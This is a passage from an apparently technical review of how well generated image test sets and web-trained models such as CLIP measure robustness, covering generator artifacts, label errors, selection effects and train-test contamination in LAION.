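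For weather, they turned to *OOD-CV* (2021), a set of real photographs of ten kinds of object, including buses, boats and chairs. It groups photographs by which property is unusual: pose, shape, texture, context or weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's 8,627 training images and generated snow, fog and rain pictures of the same ten classes. On these, accuracy stayed around 95% up to scale 1.5 and began to fall at scale 2, with fog doing the most damage. Even at scale 3 it remained above the accuracy on real weather photographs:

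| Weather in the photograph | Photographs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3 |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2 |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5 |
| Unclear | 129 | 66.7 |
| All | 500 | 68.4 |

Fog is also the hardest weather here, but with 24 photographs the standard error is about ten points, so this agreement means very little.

Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to OOD-CV, arguing that its weather photographs also differ in quality, size and noise, and that some objects are partly hidden or cut off. One of their results supports this. They used CLIP to sort the photographs by weather, and it classified 129 as unclear. If weather were the main difficulty, these should be easier than the rest, but accuracy on them is 66.7%, compared with 69% on photographs with an identified type of weather.

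Results on a larger version of the set make the explanation look incomplete. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OOD-CV-v2*, report that a ResNet-50 scores 83.9% on ordinary photographs of the ten classes and 71.5% on those with unusual weather. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs is therefore about 11 points below the 95% that Dünkel and colleagues' model reached on generated pictures. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained differently, but it suggests that a good part of the gap is not caused by weather or by flaws in the weather photographs. Generated objects are easier to classify, as they were for CLIP before ImageNet-D's selection step.

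Hidden changes in pose or shape are unlikely to account for all of the 12-point fall in accuracy between ordinary and weather photographs, because Zhao and colleagues removed photographs with several unusual properties by hand. They also tested such combinations, and accuracy was 51.4% for weather with an unusual pose and 48.3% for weather with an unusual shape. Even if undetected combinations were this difficult, they would have to make up more than a third of the weather photographs to explain the whole fall. Weather also seems to matter in its own right, since accuracy for an unusual pose without it was 76.1%.

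Differences in image quality are harder to rule out. The weather photographs came from web searches, while the ordinary ones came from existing datasets. Accuracy on clear-weather photographs from the same searches would separate the effects of weather and image quality, as would the accuracy of Dünkel and colleagues' own ResNet-50 on ordinary OOD-CV photographs. Until someone reports these results, 90% accuracy on CNS-Bench's snow images is no reason to expect 90% in real snow. The set can still show which of two models loses accuracy sooner as the generated snow gets heavier.

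## Do models fail on the change or on the generator?

If a model scores 90% on ordinary photographs and 60% on generated pictures of objects in snow, the snow did not necessarily cause the 30-point drop. The generator may have made other, unrequested changes to the pictures. Some pictures may not show the object named in the label. The test may also include only pictures that earlier models misclassified.

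### Splitting a drop into four parts

Imagine scoring one model on five collections of images, each a step further from ordinary photographs:

- A₀ is its accuracy on the original photographs.
- A₁ is its accuracy on images from the generator with no intended change.
- A₂ is its accuracy on generated images with the change, leaving out any that no longer show their class.
- A₃ is its accuracy on all the generated images with the change, including those with wrong labels.
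- A₄ is its accuracy on the finished test set, after any selection for difficulty.

The total drop is then

A₀ − A₄ = (A₀ − A₁) + (A₁ − A₂) + (A₂ − A₃) + (A₃ − A₄)

The brackets give the effects of the generator, the intended change, wrong labels and selection, in that order.

Suppose a model scores 80% on photographs, 78% on images that have only passed through the generator, and 70% once the change is added. If 5% of the images also have wrong labels, and the model's answers on those are all marked wrong, A₃ is 0.95 × 70 = 66.5%. Selection then lowers the score to 30%. Of the total drop of 50 points, the generator accounts for 2, the change for 8, wrong labels for 3.5 and selection for 36.5. Attributing the whole drop to the change would overstate its effect about sixfold.

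Few test sets come with all the necessary controls:

| Part of the drop | What isolates it | Test sets with such a control |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Photographs or plain prompts put through the generator with no intended change | ImageNet-E, LANCE, Goldilocks, CNS-Bench |
| Intended change | Generated images with and without the change, after people remove those that don't show the class | CNS-Bench (snow and cartoon style) |
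| Wrong labels | People's judgements of a random sample | LANCE, Goldilocks, CNS-Bench, ImageNet-D (after selection) |
| Selection | Scores on the pool before selection | ImageNet-D (one CLIP model) |

The four parts always add up, but their sizes can depend on one another. Selecting difficult images concentrates wrong labels, so a label problem that is trivial in the pool can dominate the finished set. The generator can also lower accuracy so far that the change can lower it only slightly more. This probably happened with Vendrow and colleagues' images of plates in grass. When the plates resembled ImageNet's, grass lowered the model's accuracy by 15 points. Ordinary prompts produced empty plates, and the model's accuracy on those in grass was 2%. If its accuracy on empty plates was about 6% even without grass, the grass lowered it by only 4 points.

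The generator can also make the intended change more or less harmful. A faint artifact may be harmless around a large dog but enough to tip the answer for a small one. Measuring this interaction requires real photographs of the change:

interaction = (drop caused by the change in generated images) − (drop caused by the same change in photographs)

If it is zero, the generated test measures the change correctly, even if all its scores are too high or too low. The controls in the table can't show this, because none includes real photographs of the change.

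### The reconstruction control in ImageNet-E

ImageNet-E has the clearest numbers on the generator's own effect. For the reconstruction control, Li and colleagues added noise to each photograph and removed it again without steering the background. They call the resulting loss of accuracy negligible compared with the loss from the edits. A selection of the drops, in percentage points, with the last two columns calculated from the others:

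| Model | Reconstruction only | Busier background | Difference | Reconstruction as a share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.97 | 13.35 | 11.38 | 15% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.66 | 13.62 | 12.96 | 5% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 1.87 | 8.40 | 6.53 | 22% |
| ViT-B | 0.83 | 8.43 | 7.60 | 10% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.69 | 4.86 | 4.17 | 14% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 4.88 | 15.28 | 10.40 | 32% |
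| CLIP, fine-tuned | 2.17 | 11.83 | 9.66 | 18% |

"Negligible" is fair for ConvNeXt-B but not for zero-shot CLIP, where reconstruction accounts for nearly a third of the drop. For simpler backgrounds, it accounts for 4.88 of the 11.56 points, or 42%.

Because the share differs by model, ranking models by raw drop can put them in the wrong order. CLIP's raw drop on busy backgrounds is 1.9 points larger than ResNet-50's, but after the control is subtracted, ResNet-50's drop is 1.0 point larger. With 4,352 photographs, a one-point difference could well be chance, so the safest reading is that the two models lose about the same amount. ViT-B and EfficientNet-B3 have almost identical raw drops but are about a point apart after the correction.

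Some of CLIP's larger loss comes from its lower starting accuracy, 80.0% against 92.7% for ResNet-50. Reconstruction lowers the odds of a right answer by similar proportions, 25% for CLIP and 23% for ResNet-50. The busier background then lowers the remaining odds by 39% for CLIP and 61% for ResNet-50. Measured by odds, CLIP is clearly less sensitive to background than ResNet-50, which is the opposite of what the raw drops suggest.

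The control is narrower than its name suggests. Because the program keeps copying the photographed animal back in, the 1.97 and 4.88 points measure damage to the background and the join, while the animal stays almost intact. They are weak evidence about test sets such as ImageNet-D, where the generator also draws the object.

The control also doesn't match ImageNet-E's size and position edits, which use half as much noise but add an inpainting network that the control doesn't use. Subtracting the control from them could correct too much or too little. When the program enlarges the animal as far as the frame allows, CLIP loses 3.33 points, less than the 4.88 it loses in the control. Subtraction would suggest that enlarging the animal helped CLIP by 1.6 points, which is possible, but the mismatched control isn't evidence for it.

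A better control would leave the animal alone and inpaint a hole of the same size elsewhere in the background, where there is room. Putting the animal back at its original size and position wouldn't help, because the animal would cover the filled hole.

LANCE's control showed a much smaller effect. Redrawing its photographs with Stable Diffusion lowered zero-shot CLIP's accuracy by only 0.4 points, though the photographs, classes and reconstruction method were all different. Diffusion models evidently have no single artifact effect that could be subtracted from every result.

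### What generators leave in an image

Research on detecting generated images gives examples of these artifacts. Much of it looks at an image's frequencies. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies are fine detail. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) describes regular patterns in generated images that typically repeat every 4, 8 or 16 pixels. Similar traces appear even without any noise removal, when a photograph passes through a generator's autoencoder, the pair of networks that compresses an image and expands it again.

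Inpainting a photograph can change even the parts outside the mask. *DiffusionPrint* (2026) examined three inpainting models that work on compressed images. These models pass the whole picture through an autoencoder, so real regions outside the mask lose fine detail and their frequencies come to resemble those of generated regions. A test set that edits photographs with Stable Diffusion therefore needs a control in which the object also goes through the autoencoder.

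The traces also differ between generators. *DRAGON* (2025) compared generated images with 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's evaluation set and found frequency patterns in the generated images that are rare in real pictures. These patterns differed even between a generator and its distilled version, a faster model trained to imitate it, so a control made with one version may not be valid for another.

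These differences can sound larger than they are. According to *Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models* (2025), the spectra of diffusion-generated images closely match those of the training images, with cosine similarities above 0.95 for every measure except some high-frequency ones. But low frequencies carry most of the energy in a natural image, so spectra can have a high overall similarity and still differ in small, consistent ways.

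Many classifiers shrink their input to 224 × 224 pixels, so they may never receive the generator's finest traces. A pattern that repeats every 4 pixels in a 512-pixel image would then repeat every 1.75 pixels. Proper resizing removes it, because a pixel grid can't represent a pattern shorter than 2 pixels. A pattern that repeats every 8 pixels survives, because it would still repeat every 3.5 pixels.

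Other traces survive resizing easily. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, 2026) studied detectors that apply a linear classifier to the features of a large pretrained vision model, such as DINOv3 or a CLIP-type network. The detectors were trained on 162,000 Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and as many ImageNet photographs, then tested on images from other generators. Among detectors whose vision model was not trained further, the best had an average AUC of 98.8%. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random generated image as more likely to be generated than a random photograph, so guessing gives 50%.

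To find out what the detectors respond to, Cozzolino and colleagues used what amounts to a reconstruction control with adjustable strength:

1. They took 1,000 photographs and ran Stable Diffusion's noise removal backwards, which gradually turns a photograph into noise.
2. They stopped at different depths, from almost no noise to pure noise.
3. From each depth they ran the generator forwards again to redraw the picture.

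The redrawn pictures stayed nearly identical to the originals up to about half the full depth. But the detectors' scores rose quickly, and the detectors began to classify the pictures as generated well before the content visibly changed. Passing photographs through the autoencoder alone had much less effect. The DINOv3 detector still correctly classified 95.5% of them as real, down from 97.9%. A control therefore has to include noise removal to the same depth as the edit, because the autoencoder alone would miss most of what these detectors respond to.

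Cozzolino and colleagues then took only the photographs whose redrawn versions the detector had flagged, and made hybrids that combined the low frequencies of one version with the high frequencies of the other. The detector's decision mostly followed the low frequencies, and restoring just the lowest ones from the photograph was enough to move it towards "real".

They also found that redrawn images vary less than photographs. Their measure was effective dimensionality, computed from the shares pⱼ of the total variance that lie along each independent direction:

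ED = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

With two directions and equal variance in each, ED is 2. If one direction holds 90% of the variance, ED falls to about 1.38. For blocks of Stable Diffusion's compressed images, ED fell until about three quarters of the full depth and then partly recovered.

These results show that CLIP-type features contain information about an image's origin, but not that this information changes which object CLIP recognises. A linear detector can pick out one faint direction among hundreds that a zero-shot classifier may barely use when choosing between "bison" and "mailbox". Only classification scores on reconstructed images can settle this, and so far the measured effect ranges from a fraction of a point in LANCE to 4.88 points in ImageNet-E. The redrawing experiments also covered only two versions of Stable Diffusion.

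### Newer generators make worse training data

One might expect generator artifacts to disappear as generators improve. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, found something less encouraging. They took thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 and generated 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using the class name as the prompt. They trained a ResNet-50 on each generator's pictures alone and tested it on real photographs. A selection of the accuracies, in per cent:

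| Source of the training images | Year | On real photographs | On new images from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5 | 83.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 |

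The decline isn't perfectly steady, but the network trained on the oldest generator's pictures does best on photographs, and the one trained on the newest generator's pictures does worst. The network trained on Qwen-Image's pictures recognises new ones from the same source almost perfectly, so it has learned its task, but that task has little to do with recognising photographs.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety and fine texture. A classifier given only depth maps, which keep shapes but remove texture, had a smaller gap between real and generated training data than one given only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder causes part of the damage. When the team passed real training photographs through it, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%, but for a network given only high frequencies, it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%.

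This is compatible with the finding by Cozzolino and colleagues that the telling traces are at low and middle frequencies, because detecting a generated image is a different task from learning from one. A detector can identify an image's origin from a small, consistent shift in the low frequencies that doesn't make a dog harder to learn. Missing fur texture can make the breed harder to learn, even if a detector doesn't need that clue.

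The lack of variety is visible in feature space, where many generators' images clustered densely around a small part of the real ones and left the rest uncovered. Detailed captions that a language model wrote from real photographs improved variety and accuracy but hardly improved texture.

Generated images that lack the variety needed for training can still be useful for testing. A network needs unusual wolves and huskies to learn the boundary between the two classes, but a test containing only typical wolves facing the camera can still correctly measure accuracy on such wolves. In the same study, networks trained on real photographs classified the generated pictures comparatively well. Its results therefore give little reason to think that a classifier's errors on ImageNet-D or Goldilocks come from artifacts.

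Generated pictures may also be too easy and too similar to test models well. The generator's part of the accuracy drop can then be negative, meaning that it raises accuracy. For example, CLIP scored about 20 points higher on ImageNet-D's pool than on ImageNet photographs. Good accuracy on generated snow scenes may reflect a few standard compositions, and a newer generator could reduce the variety further while making each picture look better.

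After fine-tuning on generated images, a network often does much better on a test from the same generator. Makers of test sets like to use such improvements as evidence, but these results also weaken that evidence. The Qwen-Image network scored 97.9% on images from its own source and 9.9% on photographs, so a gain on generated images is a poor guide to real-world performance. Gains on real pictures, such as those CNS-Bench reports on ImageNet-R, are much better evidence.

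### When the generator, the filter and the classifier are related

CLIP can influence a diffusion-generated test set at several points. It helped select the LAION images used to train Stable Diffusion, it supplies the text encoder in some versions of Stable Diffusion, and it often filters the generated images. Researchers then test CLIP, sometimes a version trained on LAION, on the resulting set.

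The bias is easiest to see in the filter. Vendrow and colleagues kept a generated image only if CLIP rated it a better match to its class name than the worst 20% of real ImageNet photographs of that class. The same filter would reject one in five of the real photographs, presumably those in which the object is small, hidden or odd, and CLIP would often get these wrong. Dünkel and colleagues kept ImageNet-trained networks out of their filter to avoid favouring the models they mainly wanted to test, but this moves the problem to CLIP and DINOv2. ImageNet-D's selection works against CLIP, so knowing that CLIP was involved is not enough to tell whether a score is too high or too low.

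The effect of the generator is harder to isolate. CLIP's accuracy of about 94% or more on ImageNet-D's pool could arise because CLIP and the generator represent "backpack" similarly, or because the backpacks are large and centred. Photograph-trained networks also do well on generated pictures, and they share nothing with CLIP, which favours the explanation based on size and position. Scoring those networks on ImageNet-D's pool would test this directly.

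The relationship is closest when a diffusion classifier labels pictures that the same diffusion model drew. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, built a test called Self-Bench to compare performance on a model's own pictures and on those of others:

1. Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3-medium each drew four pictures for every prompt. The prompts tested single objects, pairs of objects, colours, counts and positions.
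2. Three people judged each picture, and only those that all three approved went into the main set.
3. Each model, used as a classifier, had to pick the correct description from several similar ones, such as "a parking meter left of a teddy bear" and "a parking meter above a teddy bear".

All three models did well on images they had generated themselves and worse on images from the other two. Stable Diffusion 3-medium dropped the most, by 38% on object pairs and 33–40% on colour and position tasks.

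Wrong labels can't explain much of this, because people had checked the pictures. Harder prompts can't explain much of it either, at least for the pairs of objects. People approved 306 of 396 such pictures from Stable Diffusion 3-medium but only 129 from version 2.0, and the prompts that worked for the weaker generator were presumably the easier ones. Some of the other tasks have too few approved pictures to draw firm conclusions. For example, only six pictures from version 1.5 test position.

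Jeong and colleagues also found that part of the loss is easy to repair. A diffusion classifier averages its predictions over many noise levels, and for Stable Diffusion 3-medium most of those levels were useless on version 2.0's pictures. When they used 5% of a test's data to learn better weights for the levels, the model's accuracy on one test of matching colours to shapes rose from 63% to 98%. The model could evidently tell the descriptions apart, but its default settings suited its own images.

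Self-Bench is good evidence that a home advantage exists and can be large. It only suggests one for CLIP, which shares an encoder or training data with the generator but not the whole model. The diffusion classifier's weak results on CNS-Bench show that a home advantage doesn't guarantee a good score. Researchers can guard against home advantage by repeating the test with a generator and a filter from unrelated families, and trusting a ranking only if it stays the same.

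### How the makers answer these doubts

These test sets most often address the problem with human checking, which settles reasonably well whether the labels in CNS-Bench and ImageNet-D are correct. But people can't see most artifacts. Cozzolino and colleagues' redrawn photographs looked the same as the originals, and the detectors still told them apart.

Unshifted baselines measure the generator's effect more directly. Goldilocks' plain generated pictures were about as easy as photographs, but that doesn't rule out an effect from artifacts. If artifacts lowered a model's score by 5 points and simpler compositions raised it by 5, the two scores would still match. Redrawing existing photographs keeps the composition the same, so it is the better way to measure the effect of artifacts. Plain generated pictures are the better baseline for measuring the intended change, since they have the same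 simple compositions as the shifted pictures, so a test set made from text prompts needs both baselines.

Zhang and colleagues point to similar failures on ImageNet photographs that they selected in the same way. Those photographs have no generator artifacts, so models can score very low on a selected set without them. But two sets can be equally hard for different reasons, so this comparison doesn't show how much the generator contributes to the failures on ImageNet-D.

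The most convincing way to answer this question is to check a specific finding on real photographs, as Vendrow and colleagues did with their plates. A few photographs aren't enough to measure accuracy reliably, but they can show that a failure also occurs on real images. Few other claims about generated test sets have been checked even this much.

### Rankings on real and generated versions of the same shift

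Scores on generated images can be inaccurate and still show which model is best, as long as better models still score higher. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on street scenes, using 40 models that label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All 40 had trained only on Cityscapes, a set of ordinary driving photographs. The score was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area shared by the prediction and the correct answer by the total area they cover together for each class, then averages over the classes.

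The team trained an add-on for Stable Diffusion 1.5 that draws a street scene to fit a given map of labels. They then asked for the same layouts in fog, rain, snow, at night or in India. The generator's add-on never saw a real picture of these conditions, but other datasets contain some, so the team could score all 40 models on both. The correlations between the generated and real scores were:

| Source of the test images | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
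|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Fog simulator based on physics | – | – | – | 0.82 | – |

Ordinary Cityscapes scores, which require no extra images, predicted the real results for small shifts such as fog and India about as well as scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images did. At night, the generated-image scores correlated with the real results more than twice as strongly as the Cityscapes scores did. Generated images thus added the most where conditions differed most from the training data, which is also where real photographs are hardest to collect. About 500 generated images were enough for a stable result.

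This is the best evidence here that generated tests can rank models usefully, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of a drop. If three models scored 40, 50 and 60 on real night scenes and 60, 65 and 70 on generated ones, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the generated test would overstate the weakest model's score by 20 points and halve the gaps between models. At a correlation of 0.85, neighbouring models can also swap places, and a mix of old and new architectures makes a high correlation easier to reach.

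Street scenes are a favourable case as well. The label map fixes where every car and pedestrian should be, so the generator has less freedom than one given only a text prompt such as "a bench in a swimming pool". The models were also all trained on the same photographs, none were web-scale models like CLIP, and Loiseau and colleagues did not select pictures by the models' errors. For ImageNet, the closest comparison is between CNS-Bench's generated weather and OOD-CV's photographs, but it used a single ResNet-50 and so couldn't compare model rankings. Repeating it with the more than 40 classifiers that Dünkel and colleagues already tested would mostly require training them on OOD-CV's ten classes and finding more than 24 photographs of fog.

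## Have web-trained models already seen the older test sets?

CLIP's high scores on sets such as ImageNet-Sketch show robustness only if the shift is new to the model. Its training images came from the same web as the test sketches, so contamination could have raised its scores in three ways:

- Exact copies: the training set contains the test image itself.
- Near-duplicates: the training set contains the same picture with small changes, such as a crop or a smaller size.
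- Shared style: the training set contains no version of the test image, but it has many other pictures of the kind that the test treats as new, such as sketches.

If the training data contains copies or near-duplicates of test images, a model can score well by remembering those images. If the training data shares only a style with the test set, such as sketches, the model may have learned to recognise sketches, but the test then measures accuracy on a familiar kind of image. That is weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar kinds.

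### How researchers search for copies

Researchers look for test images in training data by passing every image through a network and comparing the embeddings, because comparing pixels would miss a copy that someone has resized or cropped. For each test image, they find the training image with the highest cosine similarity, which can be at most 1. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) does this with a CLIP ViT-B/32. It counts a pair as identical (hard leakage) at a similarity of 0.98 or more and as near-identical (soft leakage) from 0.95 up to 0.98.

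They tested these thresholds on Flickr30k, a collection of 31,783 photographs. They flipped, rotated, cropped, blurred or recoloured 5,000 of the photographs and searched the collection for the originals. The search found every unaltered copy at both thresholds, but only 8% of the altered ones at 0.98 and 16% at 0.95. Some alterations were drastic, such as inverted colours, but the search clearly misses many near-duplicates.

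It may also produce more false matches than the Flickr30k test suggests. At 0.95, at most about two in every ten million pairs of different photographs counted as a match in that test. A single test image forms 407 million pairs with LAION-400M, so the same rate would give each test image about 85 false matches. The true rate in LAION must be far lower, since most test images have no match at all, but we can't tell from the Flickr30k test how many of the reported matches are false.

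*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) adjusts its matching threshold for the size of the training set. It takes 5,000 images from a collection of 1.85 million, finds each one's nearest neighbour among the rest, and sets the threshold so that only 1% of these pairs would pass. Because scans of two patients can look almost the same, a match counts only as a very close neighbour, not a proven duplicate, and people then have to look at the pairs.

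### How much of ImageNet is in LAION

Ramos and colleagues found some leakage into web-scale training data for every test set they checked. The share of test images with a match in LAION-400M was 4.64% for ImageNet and ranged from 1.81% for Flickr30k to 10.67% for OpenImages, another collection of Flickr photographs. Images identical to their match usually made up less than 3% of a test set.

To measure the effect on scores, they took a CLIP model trained on LAION and compared its zero-shot accuracy on different parts of ImageNet's evaluation set:

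| Evaluation images | Number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 54.2 |
| Similarity of 0.98 or more | 271 | 60.2 |
| Similarity of 0.95 or more | 2,281 | 67.7 |
| Random sample | 2,281 | 54.8 |
| All except the 2,281 matches | 47,719 | 53.5 |

The model is 13.5 points more accurate on the leaked images than on the whole set, but there are so few leaked images that removing them lowers the overall score by only 0.6 points.

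Ramos and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a strong sign that the model benefits from having seen these images. But the leaked images may also be easier, because a picture that appears in several places on the web is probably a clear, typical view of its subject. The random sample can't rule this out, and the table gives it some support. Memorisation should help most with identical images, yet accuracy on those is lower than on the larger group, though with only 271 images the standard error is about 3 points. Scoring a model that never trained on LAION on the same 2,281 images would help to separate the two explanations.

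Leakage can also lower a score. ImageNet's training set contains identical copies of 789 evaluation images, but 778 of the copies have a different label. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scores 80.4% on the full evaluation set but only 30.2% on these 789 images, presumably because it learned the other label. It correctly classifies all 11 images whose labels match. Some of the 778 would be hard for any model, since a picture that people labelled in two ways may well show both things.

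### Two teams, two very different counts

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) also searched LAION-400M with a threshold of 0.95, but used a different CLIP model. They found near-duplicates of only 70 ImageNet evaluation images, compared with Ramos and colleagues' 2,281.

The choice of CLIP model is one likely reason the two teams' counts differ. Their counts were much closer when they searched ImageNet's training set, at 1,336 and 1,680. A model that gives slightly higher similarities would add few false matches among 1.3 million images but could add many among 400 million. Ramos and colleagues also note that their near-identical pairs often show the same person or object in different poses. Their 4.64% is therefore probably too high for true near-duplicates, while the 70 matches, or 0.14%,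 may be too low.

An earlier check, in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), compared LAION with the test sets using perceptual hashing, which reduces each image to a short code that changes little under small edits. The paper reports little or no overlap, but warns that the check was simple and may have missed some duplicates.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues' counts are most useful for comparing test sets, because they used the same method for all of them:

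| Test set | Images | Near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set | Near-duplicates in LAION-400M | Closest match is in LAION-400M, not ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet evaluation set | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 | 16.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 | 97.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 | 87.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 5 | 47.4 |
| ObjectNet, classes shared with ImageNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 | 63.2 |

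ObjectNet has no near-duplicates in either training set, as expected, since people took its photographs specially for the test. ImageNet-Sketch has the most near-duplicates in LAION, but only 3.1% of its images have one. Yet for almost every sketch, LAION contains a more similar image than any in ImageNet. Most of the overlap is therefore in style and subject, which a search for copies doesn't detect.

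### Leakage in data for vision-language models

Vision-language models usually train further on smaller collections of images with questions and answers, and these can contain test images too. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) assembled such a collection, with 17 million images, and compared it with the images in 66 public test sets. A network designed to detect copies, again with a threshold of 0.95, flagged 1.02% of FineVision's images, compared with 2.15% to 3.05% for three older collections. These rates aren't comparable with those of Ramos and colleagues, because they are shares of the training images, not the test images.

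Wiedmann and colleagues then removed the flagged images and retrained a small model on each collection. Its average score on 11 tests fell by 1.6 points for FineVision and by 2.7 to 3.7 points for the others. These drops are several times the 0.6-point effect for CLIP on ImageNet, perhaps because answers can leak along with the images in these collections.

Some of the drop may come from losing useful training data rather than from removing leaked test images. The flagged images include charts that share a template with a test chart but contain different numbers, and these are legitimate training material. Removing the same number of similar but unflagged images would show how much this loss contributes. Because a match doesn't prove contamination, Wiedmann and colleagues left the flagged images in the released version of FineVision. Anyone who trains on it and reports scores on these tests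 needs to remove the flagged images first.

### The LAION pruning experiment

To find out how much copies of test images in the training data contribute to CLIP's robustness, Mayilvahanan and colleagues first looked at how accuracy varies with similarity. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the test sketches least similar to its training images and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. This correlation could arise without memorisation, because a typical sketch of a common object is both easy to recognise and likely to have close matches. So the team removed the close matches from the training data and trained CLIP again.

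They had to decide how close is too close. An ImageNet-trained model has also seen images that somewhat resemble the test images, so a fair comparison should give CLIP no closer match than that model had. For a test image t, let

s_IN(t) = the highest similarity between t and any ImageNet training image

The program then removes a LAION image x if s(t, x) > s_IN(t) for any t in the test set.

Suppose the test image is a sketch of a terrier, and the most similar image in ImageNet is a photograph of a terrier, with a similarity of 0.60. The program removes a copy of the sketch, which has a similarity of 0.99, and a different terrier sketch at 0.75. It keeps a teapot sketch at 0.40, unless the teapot sketch is too similar to another test image.

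To save computing time, they started from LAION-200M, the 199.8 million images that remain after removing duplicates within LAION-400M. This step alone cost CLIP less than a point on ImageNet-Sketch. They also added ImageNet's training photographs, so that CLIP would have matches as close as the ImageNet-trained model's, and then trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on each version of the data. Zero-shot accuracy in per cent:

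| Images removed from LAION-200M plus ImageNet | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 23.3 | 44.0 |
| Too close to ImageNet's evaluation set | 0.4 million | 68.6 | 49.6 | 72.7 | 23.5 | 45.1 |
| Too close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 22.7 | 44.1 |
| Too close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 23.4 | 45.1 |
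| Too close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 44.4 |

(The sixth test set is ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of ordinary photographs.)

Removing the images too close to ImageNet-Sketch lowers accuracy on that set by 5.4 points, and doing the same for ImageNet-R lowers accuracy on it by 3.4 points. For ImageNet's own evaluation set, the change is less than 0.1 points. Leaked copies are therefore unlikely to matter much to CLIP's overall ImageNet score, even if Ramos and colleagues' higher count is right. Differences of about a point in the table may be due to chance. For example, ObjectNet accuracy rose by 1.1 points when the program removed images close to ImageNet's evaluation set.

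Measured by effective robustness, close matches appear to explain only part of CLIP's advantage. For ImageNet-trained models, an ImageNet accuracy of 68% predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP scores 50.2% before pruning and 44.8% after, so its advantage over that prediction shrinks from about 36 points to 31, or by roughly 15%. The pruned CLIP also scores 17 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch than an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 (27.6%), although it scores 9 points lower on ImageNet, where the ResNet-101 reaches 77.2%.

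Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns features that generalise better because its training data is large and diverse. Their experiment shows that copies and very close matches aren't the main cause of CLIP's performance, but it doesn't show what kind of diversity matters. Pruning equalises only the closest match, not the number of fairly close ones. After pruning, LAION still had 8.9 million images just below the cut-off for ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet had 131,000.

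Another of their results suggests that broader similarity matters a lot. When they kept only the 100 million images in LAION-200M closest to the six test sets, CLIP's average accuracy stayed at 50.7%. It was 43.7% when they cut LAION to the same size with a method that ignored the test sets.

### CLIP trained without renditions

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, removed an entire style of image from the training data. It divided images into natural ones, which keep fine texture, and renditions, whose texture is flat or simplified. Natural images are mostly photographs but include realistic computer renders. A third category, "ambiguous", covered mixed cases such as a tattoo on a clearly visible arm.

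One researcher labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, and the team used 13,000 of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest of LAION-200M. The classifiers accepted an image only at high confidence, with 98% precision on a validation set. This produced 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and left out nearly two thirds of the dataset as too uncertain.

They also cleaned the test sets, which contained some images of the wrong kind. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images they checked by hand, 22 were natural and another 119 were ambiguous. Such images let a model that can only recognise photographs score some points on a test of renditions.

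The team then trained CLIP on different sets of 57 million images. Average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, in per cent:

| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random selection from LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions falls by more than half, but accuracy on natural images is slightly higher than with a random selection, so the filtering didn't simply produce a worse training set. The last row is stronger evidence of this, because replacing 13 million natural images with renditions restores all of the lost accuracy. The proportional loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, which makes it less likely that more photographs alone would recover the lost accuracy.

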